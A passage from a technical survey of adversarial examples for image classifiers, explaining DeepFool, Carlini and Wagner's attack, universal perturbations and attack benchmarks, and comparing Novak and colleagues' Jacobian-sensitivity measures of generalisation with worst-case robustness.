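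The definition compares the new label with the network's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. A network that gave every image the same label would have no decision boundary, so its score would be infinite. The score is therefore only meaningful alongside the test error.

### A straight boundary

Suppose there are two classes and the classifier computes f(x) = w · x + b, with one label where f is positive and the other where it is negative. The boundary f = 0 is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat sheet in many dimensions. To reach it from x, the perturbation has to satisfy w · r = −f(x). The shortest r that does this lies along w, the direction in which the score changes fastest. This gives

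r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖₂²) w

with length |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. Geometrically, r carries x straight to the hyperplane at a right angle.

With w = (3, 4) and a score of 5, ‖w‖₂ is 5 and its square is 25. The perturbation is r = −(5/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. It changes the score by 3 × (−0.6) + 4 × (−0.8) = −5, which brings it to zero.

If the attacker measures size by L-infinity instead, both entries should move by the same distance, |f(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Here that is 5/7, so r = (−0.71, −0.71). This is a sign step like the one in the fast gradient sign method, but its size is calculated from the score rather than fixed in advance.

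### A curved boundary

A network's boundary isn't flat, so DeepFool applies the same formula repeatedly. At the current point, it replaces f with its linear approximation, using the gradient of f in place of w, and moves to the nearest point where that approximation equals zero. Then it recomputes the score and gradient there and moves again. The perturbation is the sum of the steps.

With a single input, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. For example, f(x) = x² − 1 has slope 2x and a boundary at x = 1, and the search starts at x = 2.

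| Step | x | f(x) | Slope | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.5625 | 2.5 | 1.025 |
| 3 | 1.025 | 0.0506 | 2.05 | 1.0003 |

The points approach 1 quickly but never pass it, because this curve bends upwards and each tangent line reaches zero slightly too early. The label still hasn't changed at 1.0003, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. In the example, this stretches it from −0.9997 to about −1.02, which puts x at 0.98, where f is negative. The perturbation for the flat boundary also needs stretching, since the projection lands exactly on the boundary.

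### Choosing among many boundaries

With K classes, there are K − 1 boundaries an image could cross into another class. For each other class, DeepFool computes the gap between the original class's score and that class's score, along with the gradient of that gap. Dividing the gap by the length of its gradient gives the approximate distance to the boundary, and DeepFool steps towards the nearest one.

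The nearest boundary isn't always the one for the class with the second-highest score. If a class scores 1 below the current label and the gradient of the score difference has length 0.5, its boundary is about 2 away. If another class scores 3 below but the gradient of its score difference has length 3, its boundary is only about 1 away, so DeepFool moves the input toward that one.

This rule is exact for a linear classifier, because the inputs that share a label form a region with flat faces, and the shortest way out is through the closest face. For a network, DeepFool computes a new flat approximation of the faces at every step and may switch to a different target class. Each step requires the gradients of all the class scores (the full Jacobian), which the fast gradient sign method does not need.

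### How the early attacks compared

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues on the same networks. The sign method needs a preset ε, so they used the smallest value that fooled a network on 90% of the images. The L2 columns below show the score ρ estimated with each attack, so a lower value means the attack found shorter perturbations. The L-infinity columns show the largest change to any pixel value divided by the largest value in the image.

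| Network | DeepFool, L2 | L-BFGS, L2 | Sign method, L2 | DeepFool, L-infinity | Sign method, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | – | 0.035 | – | – |
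| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | – | 0.047 | – | – |

The sign method's perturbations were 13 and 25 times as long as DeepFool's on the two ImageNet networks. On the MNIST network LeNet, they were as long as the image.

The L2 comparison overstates the difference between the attacks, because Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy designed the sign method for the L-infinity norm. In the L-infinity columns, DeepFool's advantage is a factor of about 2 to 3, compared with 3.5 to 5 in L2. Part of the remaining gap arises because the sign method used the same ε for every image, set large enough for the harder ones, while DeepFool found a separate perturbation length for each image.

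The comparison with L-BFGS is fairer, because both attacks look for short L2 perturbations. DeepFool found perturbations 4% to 23% shorter, and it was at least 30 times faster on all four networks. On the Network in Network model, it took 1.1 seconds per image, while L-BFGS took more than 50. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. The sign method was still about four to ten times faster than DeepFool.

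DeepFool was fast enough to make measuring networks trained on ImageNet practical. CaffeNet's score of 0.0027 means that the perturbations DeepFool found to change its label had, on average, about 1/370 of the photograph's norm. The ImageNet scores are roughly a tenth of those for CIFAR-10. The number of classes may partly explain the difference, since an ImageNet photograph has 999 rival classes whose boundaries could be nearby, compared with nine for a CIFAR-10 picture.

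### Training on the examples, and measuring the result

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues next trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes over the data, using only perturbed images. They did this once with DeepFool's examples and once with the sign method's, and measured robustness with DeepFool. DeepFool's examples raised the robustness of the MNIST networks by 50% and that of the Network in Network model by about 40%. The sign method's examples sometimes lowered it. The test errors on ordinary images moved in the same directions:

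| Network | Extra training on clean images | On DeepFool examples | On sign-method examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

They attribute this to the sign method's overly large perturbations. A strongly perturbed 1 can really look like a 7, and training a network to label it a 1 teaches it something false. To test this, they doubled and tripled the length of DeepFool's perturbations before training on the perturbed images, and robustness fell as the length grew.

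Perturbation size can't be the whole explanation. The sign perturbations for LeNet on MNIST were about as large as those Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used in 2014, when adversarial training slightly reduced the test error. But Goodfellow and colleagues based half of the loss on clean images and generated new adversarial examples at every training step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues left out the clean images and used the same perturbed set for all five passes. They acknowledge that the two set-ups differ significantly.

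Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained the Network in Network model on sign-method examples again, more gently, and tracked its robustness with both the sign method and DeepFool. The sign method exaggerated the improvement and missed a loss of robustness after the first pass, which DeepFool detected. A researcher using only the sign method, the weaker attack, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about that training.

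### Why the measured distance is an upper limit

Like the distortions from the L-BFGS search, DeepFool's distances are upper limits on the true minimum. A lower limit would require a proof that no closer adversarial example exists. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote that their algorithm is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation, though they believed its results were good approximations.

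DeepFool can miss the nearest point on the boundary, even in two dimensions. Let f(x, y) = xy − 1 and start at (3, 1). DeepFool's first step goes to (2.8, 0.4), and it ends near (2.794, 0.358), at a distance of 0.674. The nearest point on the boundary f = 0 is about (2.923, 0.342), at a distance of 0.662. DeepFool's main direction comes from the gradient at the starting point, which points in a slightly different direction from the gradient where it reaches the boundary. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) explains that the shortest perturbation must be parallel to the gradient at the point where it meets the boundary, a condition DeepFool's result doesn't satisfy. Its improved version, SuperDeepFool, adds a projection step that turns the perturbation towards that gradient.

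The excess in this example is only 2%. For real networks it can be far larger, as a slower attack soon showed.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner returned in 2016 to the penalty approach of Szegedy and colleagues, with a different measure of success. Their L2 attack on a target class t solves

minimise ‖r‖₂² + c × max(highest rival logit − logit of t, 0)

The second term measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score among the other classes. It falls to zero once the target's score matches that score, so making the model more confident than necessary doesn't reduce the term further. A version with an extra constant lets the attacker require the target's score to exceed the others by a chosen margin.

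The single-pixel example from the discussion of L-BFGS shows the benefit. The target trails by 2 − 4r, so the label changes when r passes 0.5. Minimising r² + c × max(2 − 4r, 0) gives r = 0.2 when c is 0.1, which is too small to change the label. But every c of 0.25 or more gives exactly 0.5, whereas only one value of c gave the right answer with the cross-entropy loss.

In deep networks, giving the success term a very large weight c makes the optimiser move towards the target class without keeping the perturbation small. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works. They compared seven formulas for the success term, and the best found perturbations about a third as long as the worst. Cross-entropy did badly because the size of its gradient was, on average, about one millionth at the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example, so no fixed c could balance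 it against the distance term throughout the search.

They keep each pixel between 0 and 1 by writing it as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and optimising v. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays valid whatever value v takes. They also start the search from several random points near the image, in case one run gets stuck.

The L-infinity norm needed a separate method because it depends only on the largest entry of r. Gradient descent reduces that entry while another grows past it, and the two can keep alternating as the largest. Carlini and Wagner penalise every entry above a threshold and lower the threshold by 10% each time the search succeeds.

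To compare their targeted attack with DeepFool, they attacked the wrong classes one by one and kept the closest result, using a sample of 100 classes on ImageNet. These are the average L2 lengths on a pixel scale from 0 to 1:

| Data | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 |

On this CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool overestimated the distance to the boundary by at least a factor of five. Carlini and Wagner's attack gave a better estimate but was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks. The gain was also smaller for L-infinity, and on CIFAR-10 a version of the sign method that takes many small steps found slightly smaller perturbations than their attack did (0.0078 against 0.0092).

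Carlini and Wagner mainly wanted to test defensive distillation. DeepFool, like the softmax version of JSMA, failed on distilled networks because the gradients vanished, so anyone who trusted it would have concluded that the defence worked. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack succeeded on every image. The average distance it found on MNIST was 1.7 with distillation and 1.36 without. On CIFAR-10, distillation roughly doubled the distance, from 0.17 to 0.36, but both values are well below what DeepFool had found on the undefended network.

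### How close to the true minimum?

For a small enough network, a program can prove that no closer adversarial example exists. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used this technique, called formal verification, to find the smallest change that alters the label for images on a small MNIST model. Carlini and Wagner's attack came within 12% of that minimum. The attack was therefore fairly accurate on this small digit classifier, but the result is weak evidence of how large its error is on a network for photographs.

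Later attacks removed the search over c. The DDN ("decoupling direction and norm") attack maximizes the loss within a given L2 length, and gradually reduces that length to find the shortest perturbation that still works. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) extends this idea to other norms. Its attack needs far fewer steps than Carlini and Wagner's because it doesn't have to balance distance against confidence.

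In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of such attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They used the shortest perturbation that any attack found for an image as the best estimate of that image's true distance. They then scored each attack by how closely it matched these estimates over the whole test set, with 100% meaning it always matched them.

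The benchmark measures how far each distance an attack finds falls below the largest of the best known distances, and a distance above that largest value adds zero. The score is the attack's total divided by the best possible total, not a ratio of the distances themselves. Suppose the best known distances for three images are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and an attack finds 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2. The attack's total is 0.7 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.1 and the best possible is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.4, so it scores 1.1/1.4, or 79%.

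The table shows scores for L2 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks. The column for a single gradient step uses the best step length for each image.

| Network | Single gradient step | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.5% | 67.2% | 96% | 98% |
| Certified defence | 45.6% | 58% | 58.2% | 88.7% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 25.6% | 27.1% | 81.3% | 97.9% |
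| Adversarial training with extra data augmentation | 35.9% | 50% | 94.4% | 96.6% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 38.6% | 1.2% | 79% | 83.2% |

DeepFool still takes little computation. The original program used 4 forward and 24 backward passes per image on the undefended network, while DDN used 1,000 of each. But DeepFool does worst where an accurate measurement matters most. On the last network it changed the label of 91.9% of images, but its perturbations were so long that its score was close to zero. The single gradient step did much better there, so DeepFool isn't reliably stronger than that earlier method.

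Software adds another source of error. Another library's version of DeepFool scored 47.9% on the undefended network, and a third library's version crashed on some batches of images. No attack reached 100% on average across the networks. Cinà and colleagues suggest combining several attacks, but even the best combined result is only an upper limit on the distance.

### One perturbation for most images

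DeepFool also became a component of another attack. The perturbations discussed so far are made for one image at a time. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016, published at a conference in 2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single vector v that changes the label of most images when added to them. They required that the size of v not exceed a budget ξ and that the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes, reach a chosen level.

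The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. If v already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on to the next image. Otherwise it runs DeepFool from the perturbed image, adds the resulting step to v, and shrinks v to fit the budget if it is too large. It makes several passes through the set, stopping when the fooling rate is high enough.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each vector from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. With pixel values from 0 to 255, they limited each vector to an L2 norm of 2,000 or an L-infinity norm of 10, both about 4% of the average image's norm.

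| Network | Fooling rate, L2 | Fooling rate, L-infinity | L-infinity vector on the other five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

The vectors therefore work on new images and, less often, on networks they weren't made for. The highest rates in the last column are between closely related networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. A vector computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes later methods that need even less data, including one that derives universal perturbations from Jacobians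 with a small number of images and another that uses no data.

A perturbation that works on nearly every image has to be longer than one made for a single image. Multiplying CaffeNet's DeepFool score of 0.0027 by an average image length of about 50,000 gives a length of around 135 for a single-image perturbation. The universal vector is about 15 times as long. Even so, a random vector of the same length as the universal one fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of the images, and a random vector would have to be about ten times longer to fool it on most of them.

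### Directions that images share

If the boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, a vector that crossed one would be no more likely than a random vector to cross the others. To see how closely the boundaries align, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took many validation images and computed the shortest perturbation they could find that changed the label of each, which is roughly perpendicular to the nearby boundary. They scaled these vectors to equal length, combined them in a matrix and computed its singular values, which indicate how many directions are needed to describe the collection. The singular values for CaffeNet fell quickly compared with the slow decline for random vectors, so a small number of directions accounts for much of the collection.

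They then took the 100 most important directions and drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the space those directions span. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of a separate set of images, against 10% for a random vector from the full space. An ImageNet crop has about 150,000 dimensions, so a random vector of length 2,000 from the full space has a component of length only about 50 along any given 100 of them. Nearly all of the vector lies in directions that hardly affect the label. The directions that matter are much the same from one image to the next, but they are a tiny share of those available, so a network can have low average-case sensitivity and high worst-case sensitivity.

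Shared directions don't fully explain a universal perturbation. In a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary has the same orientation everywhere, but a vector that pushes images of the first class across it pushes images of the second class further from it. One vector can therefore fool the classifier on only one class. With 1,000 classes, a single vector can fool the classifier on most classes by pushing nearly all images towards a few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed this in GoogLeNet when they recorded the label that most images of each class received after the perturbation. For most classes, it was one of a few dominant labels, although the algorithm didn't target any particular label. They suggest that the dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space, but they didn't measure the regions.

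A network also has more than one universal perturbation. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues processed the training images in a different order, they got a different vector, and any two of the five they compared were nearly at right angles. This makes the weakness hard to remove by training. They made ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and trained the network for five more passes, adding one of them to each image half the time. A newly computed vector still had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7%. When they repeated the procedure on the retrained network, the rate was 80%.

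## Sensitivity on average: Novak and colleagues, 2018

The fast gradient sign method, JSMA and DeepFool all look for directions in which a network is unusually sensitive. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, instead measured how sensitive networks are in a typical direction. They wanted to know why some networks do better than others on ordinary images outside their training data.

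### More weights, fewer mistakes

Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, say that the VC dimension and similar classical measures describe many learning algorithms well but fail to explain why deep networks generalise. The VC dimension measures how flexible a family of classifiers is, as the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three points but not for four. By this standard, a model flexible enough to fit anything should generalise badly. Deep networks usually have far more weights than training images, so they should memorise their training data and fail on new images.

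Novak and colleagues compared 2,160 fully connected networks that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. The network that generalised best was one of the largest, with about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest network that could fit the data. Its training loss was also many orders of magnitude higher than that of some networks that generalised worse, so failure to fit the training images doesn't explain why the small networks did badly.

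Novak and colleagues suspected that counting weights is the wrong way to measure complexity. For example, x³ sin x has a more complicated formula than x, but it is practically constant when x is between −0.01 and 0.01, where it never exceeds 0.00000001. Similarly, a network with a billion weights might compute a simple function in the small part of the input space where real images lie, so they measured how much the output varies around real images.

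### The two measures

Novak and colleagues mainly measure sensitivity using the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities at each test image. They take its Frobenius norm and average this over the test set, without using the correct labels. They also tried the Jacobian of the logits and report that it predicted test performance less well, though they don't show those results.

The other measure counts linear pieces. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given image, and the pattern across units identifies the linear piece containing the image. Novak and colleagues shifted a test image sideways in small steps until it returned to its starting position, and counted how many times a unit switched along the way. These shifts trace a closed loop through image space that stays close to pictures a person would accept as ordinary. Sotoudeh and Thakur later counted pieces along a different path, a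 straight line from an image towards its adversarial counterpart.

The Jacobian norm measures how steep the function is within a piece, and the count of switches indicates how often the slope changes.

### From random noise to the Frobenius norm

Suppose every entry of the perturbation r is independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance v. Take one output with derivatives 3 and −1 with respect to two inputs. To first order, this output changes by 3r₁ − r₂, and the square of that change is

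9r₁² − 6r₁r₂ + r₂²

On average r₁² and r₂² both equal v, and r₁r₂ equals zero because the two entries are independent. The expected squared change is therefore 9v + v = 10v, which is v times the sum of the squared derivatives. The same holds for any number of inputs. Adding up all the outputs gives

average of ‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖₂² ≈ v × F²

where F is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. If F is 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, then v is 0.0001, the expected squared change is 0.0009, and the root-mean-square change is 0.03. The formula is exact only in the limit of very small noise, because it replaces the network by its linear approximation at x.

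### How much worse is the worst direction?

Any Jacobian stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions in the input space by its own factor, called a singular value. The largest singular value, s, is the greatest output change per unit of L2 length that a small perturbation can cause, so it measures worst-case sensitivity near the image. F² is the sum of the squares of all the singular values.

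A random direction of length 1 has, on average, 1/d of its squared length along each of the d perpendicular directions. Its mean squared gain is therefore F²/d, and its root-mean-square gain is F/√d. The worst direction beats this by a factor of

√d × s / F

The size of the factor depends on how many singular values share the total. With K classes, at most K − 1 can be nonzero, because softmax probabilities add up to 1 and the change in the last one follows from the changes in the others. For a given s, F ranges from s, when only one singular value is nonzero, to s√(K − 1), when all K − 1 are equal. The worst direction is therefore between √(d/(K − 1)) and √d times as damaging as a typical random one.

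| Images | d | K | Smallest ratio | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 9.3 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, cropped to 24 by 24 | 1,728 | 10 | 13.9 | 41.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 18.5 | 55.4 |
| ImageNet crop | 150,528 | 1,000 | 12.3 | 388 |

Novak and colleagues used the cropped version of CIFAR-10 in their largest experiment. The ratios apply to perturbations measured by L2 length. For a single score under L2, the ratio is √d whatever the weights are. In the 2014 example of a linear score under an L-infinity budget, it reached √d only when all the weights had equal magnitude.

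Here are two possible Jacobians for full-size CIFAR-10 images, both with a Frobenius norm of 3:

| Nonzero singular values | Gain in a typical random direction | Gain in the worst direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, equal to 3 | 0.054 | 3 | 55.4 |
| Nine, each equal to 1 | 0.054 | 1 | 18.5 |

Gaussian noise changes the output of both by the same mean-square amount, so a researcher who measured only that would call them equally sensitive. But an attacker can change the first one's output three times as much as the second's.

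Trained networks are much more sensitive in some directions than in others. *Neural Expansion* (2026) examines the Jacobian of a network's last hidden layer, which can have many more nonzero singular values than the Jacobian of the softmax output. For a CIFAR-10 network, typically only 10 to 15 were clearly above zero. If 15 singular values were equal and the rest were zero, the network would be 14 times as sensitive in the worst direction as in a random one, and unequal values would make the ratio higher. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) uses the spread of the singular values to measure the effective number of sensitive directions. The two Jacobians in the table would score 1 and 9 on this measure.

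Average-case and worst-case sensitivity can't vary independently at a given image. With ten classes, s always lies between F/3 and F, so if one network has a tenth of another's Frobenius norm at an image, its worst-case gain there is at most three tenths of the other's. A low average therefore limits how fast the softmax probabilities can change in the worst direction. The link is much looser with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where s can be as small as F/32.

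### Flatter near the training images

Novak and colleagues first checked whether networks behave differently near real data. They trained a 20-layer ReLU network on MNIST 128 times and measured the Jacobian norm along ellipses through image space. Some ellipses passed through three training digits of different classes, and others through three of the same class. For comparison, they also used random ellipses, which almost certainly did not pass near a real digit.

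The norm stayed roughly constant along the random ellipses. Along the ellipses through training digits, it dropped sharply near each digit and rose in between, rising more between digits of different classes. The density of switching units followed the same pattern.

Part of the drop in the Jacobian norm may come from softmax. A trained network is very confident about its training digits, and softmax probabilities barely move when they are close to 0 or 1. But confidence can't explain why fewer hidden units switch near the training data, because those counts don't involve softmax.

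This result agrees with Shalizi's 2014 suggestion that training makes a network behave well at its training images but doesn't require it to be smooth between them. The experiment doesn't measure how far the flat region extends in the most sensitive direction. An adversarial digit is much closer to its original than the midpoint between two training digits is to either of them, and an ellipse that connects three digits is unlikely to run along the direction an attacker would choose.

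### Changing one thing at a time

Novak and colleagues next compared pairs of networks that differed in only one setting. Except in the data augmentation study, they kept only pairs in which both networks had fitted the whole training set.

Training on correct labels instead of random ones reduced both the generalisation gap and the Jacobian norm, because random labels force a network to give different answers to similar images. Data augmentation by shifting and flipping the training images also reduced both. So did replacing HardSigmoid units, whose output is flat outside a short range, with ReLU units. This last result surprised Novak and colleagues, because a unit with a limited output range might seem safer.

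Finally, networks trained on small batches of images had smaller gaps and lower norms than networks trained on all 50,000 images at once. The full-batch networks used L-BFGS, while the others used various forms of gradient descent, so the result may also reflect the optimiser. The count of switching units agreed with the Jacobian norm in the other comparisons but not in this one.

Few of the networks trained with augmentation reached 100% accuracy on the original training images, and lower training accuracy alone would shrink the gap between training and test accuracy. Novak and colleagues therefore also checked test accuracy and found that augmentation had raised it in every case.

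### Thousands of networks at once

For the main experiment, they trained 335,671 networks with randomly chosen settings. The networks had between 2 and 65 layers and between 1 and 65,536 units per layer, and each used one of five activation functions and one of five optimisers. The comparison included the 2,160 networks that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly and 2,097 that reached at least 99.9% training accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For a network with 100% training accuracy, the generalisation gap is the test error.

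Networks with lower Jacobian norms had smaller gaps on both datasets, and a smaller set of experiments gave the same result. Novak and colleagues present this as scatter plots and give no correlation coefficient, so the exact strength of the relation is hard to judge. The search also favoured small networks. Only a few had 65,536 units per layer, and all had just two layers.

The number of switching units didn't correlate with the gap across networks of different sizes. A larger network has more units to switch, whatever function it computes. Suppose we replace every hidden unit in a network with one hidden layer by two identical copies and halve their outgoing weights. The number of switches doubles, but the network still computes the same function, so its Jacobian norm stays the same.

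### One image at a time

Novak and colleagues also found that the Jacobian norm at a single test image predicts the loss there, though the relation isn't linear. Images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude lower than those of correctly classified ones.

The explanation is again softmax. If p is the probability of the correct class, and all the logits are about equally steep everywhere, then the gradient of p has a length roughly proportional to

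p × (1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.0099 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. The output is equally flat whether the network is confidently right or confidently wrong, so a low norm at a single image indicates confidence, not correctness.

### A different question from the attackers'

Novak and colleagues relate their work to adversarial examples, citing the papers on the fast gradient sign method, JSMA and universal perturbations. They describe these attacks as moving in directions of high sensitivity to find points where a network generalises badly. In their view, such work links a very specific kind of perturbation to a very specific kind of generalisation, performance on a tiny, adversarial subset of the possible images. Their own study links sensitivity to random perturbations with performance on ordinary test images.

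An attack changes the image, either by a fixed amount or until it reaches the decision boundary, and checks whether the label changes. The Jacobian norm measures the slope of the probabilities at the original image, which doesn't show whether a perturbation would change the label.

The results can therefore both be right. A network can have a small generalisation gap and low average-case sensitivity while every test image has an adversarial example nearby, since a test set contains almost no adversarial images. Novak and colleagues mention several studies from the same period that found a correlation between some measures of adversarial robustness and generalisation, and they don't claim that the two are unrelated. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran make the same distinction in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) and say they measure only average-case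 robustness.

### Why a flat output can have a boundary nearby

The distance to the decision boundary depends on how far the correct class is ahead of the others as well as on the Jacobian, so a small Jacobian alone doesn't mean that the boundary is far away.

Suppose a classifier with two classes has a gap of 2 between its logits at some image, and the gap shrinks by 4 for each unit of distance in the steepest direction. If the logits are linear, the boundary is 0.5 away. Now multiply all the logits by a constant. The gap and its slope grow by the same factor, so every image keeps its label and the boundary stays where it was. The softmax Jacobian changes enormously:

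| Logits multiplied by | Logit gap | Slope of the gap | Probability of the predicted class | Frobenius norm of the softmax Jacobian | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 0.99995 | 0.0013 | 0.5 |

By the last row, the Jacobian norm has fallen by a factor of more than 450, but the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before. Defensive distillation similarly reduced the Jacobian norm of real networks, but Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded on every image.

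When the logits are large, the softmax Jacobian is nearly zero except in a narrow band around the boundary, where it is very large. The average norm over a test set then mostly reflects how many test images fall in that band. This would explain why the average norm predicts test error, since a network that leaves many ordinary images close to a boundary will probably get many of them wrong. But an image well outside the band can still be close enough for an attacker to push it across the boundary. In the last row of the table, for example, the norm is close to zero half a unit from the boundary.

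Using the logits avoids the saturation but still leaves out the lead. *Neural Expansion* proves a bound that includes both sensitivity and the lead. In a given singular direction, the distance to the boundary is at least the correct class's lead minus an allowance for curvature, all divided by a multiple of the singular value. Ignoring the allowance and the multiple, a network with a lead of 10 and a singular value of 5 is safe up to a distance of 2. A network with a lead of 1 and a singular value of 1 is five times less sensitive but is safe only up to a distance of 1.

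The same paper follows a fully connected MNIST network through training and measures how far an image can move in each singular direction before the network changes its label. After one pass over the data, the distance was fairly even across directions and averaged about 7 in the paper's units. After 50 passes, the average had risen to 11.5. The increase came from the less sensitive directions, while the distance in the most sensitive ones shrank. Training had made this network more tolerant of most changes but less tolerant of the few an attacker would look for. This is only one small network, and the paper doesn't compare these distances with those a strong attack would find.

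### Does the correlation hold for other networks?

Novak and colleagues tested only fully connected networks, which are rarely used for photographs. Forouzesh and colleagues tested the measure on four convolutional networks from the VGG and ResNet families, trained on CIFAR-10. They compared it with a simpler measure, the variance of the change in the output when Gaussian noise is added to the input. The table gives the correlation of each measure with test loss, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation.

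| Measure | After softmax | On the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | 0.116 | 0.414 |
| Output variance under noise | 0.381 | 0.648 |

The measure that Novak and colleagues had recommended did worst, and softmax and logits ranked in the opposite order from theirs. Forouzesh and colleagues attribute this to saturation, since a network that is confidently wrong has a low softmax Jacobian but a high loss.

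The two groups may disagree largely because they tried to predict different outcomes. Novak and colleagues predicted the gap in accuracy, which doesn't change when all the logits double. Forouzesh and colleagues predicted the cross-entropy loss, which is very high for confident mistakes. Larger logits increase both this loss and the sensitivity of the logits, so the two would correlate to some extent even if sensitivity were unrelated to accuracy. Forouzesh and colleagues note that dividing the logits by a constant reduces the loss and the sensitivity without changing the accuracy, and they suggest calibrating the networks first.

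(Their printed formula has another difficulty. It takes the variance of the average output, and the average of the softmax probabilities is always 1/K, so the measure after softmax should be zero for every network. They must have calculated that entry in some other way.)

In a wider comparison of popular convolutional networks, each in several sizes and trained on part of CIFAR-10, the correlation between the logarithms of noise sensitivity and test loss was 0.97. The correlation was this high partly because the networks differed greatly, which makes them easier to rank than four good ones. Sensitivity predicted the loss even when Forouzesh and colleagues measured it before training, as long as they drew the initial weights from a standard normal distribution and used no regularisation. In that experiment, at least, sensitivity must have reflected something about the network's design, since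 the network hadn't yet learned anything.

### Only among networks that fit the data

A network that gives every image the same probabilities has a Jacobian of zero but does no better than chance. Low sensitivity can therefore be a good sign only in a network that has learned the training data, which is why Novak and colleagues excluded nearly all networks that had not.

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) did not apply that restriction in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*. They trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% of the labels randomised and no explicit regularisation. At each training image they computed the largest singular value of the Jacobian, which measures sensitivity in the worst-case direction, and then averaged over the images by taking the root mean square.

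As the networks grew, their sensitivity rose until they were just large enough to fit every training label, and then it fell. The test error also peaked near that size and fell afterwards, a pattern known as double descent. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, behaved similarly. The relation that Novak and colleagues found therefore applies only to networks large enough to fit the training data.

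The largest singular value also follows test error, as the arithmetic above would suggest, because with ten classes it can't differ much from the Frobenius norm. (For logits the limit is K instead of K − 1.) Gamba and colleagues measured the slope and not the distance to the boundary, so by their measure a larger network can be less sensitive in its worst direction and still be easy to fool.

The pattern may not continue indefinitely. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023), an upper bound on the sensitivity of fully connected networks and their test loss both appeared to rise again at the largest widths.

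### Why would a larger network be less sensitive?

Novak and colleagues found that larger networks tend to be less sensitive. They guessed that this is because a large network can fit the same images in many ways, including many smooth ones, while a small network has to use extreme weights to fit them.

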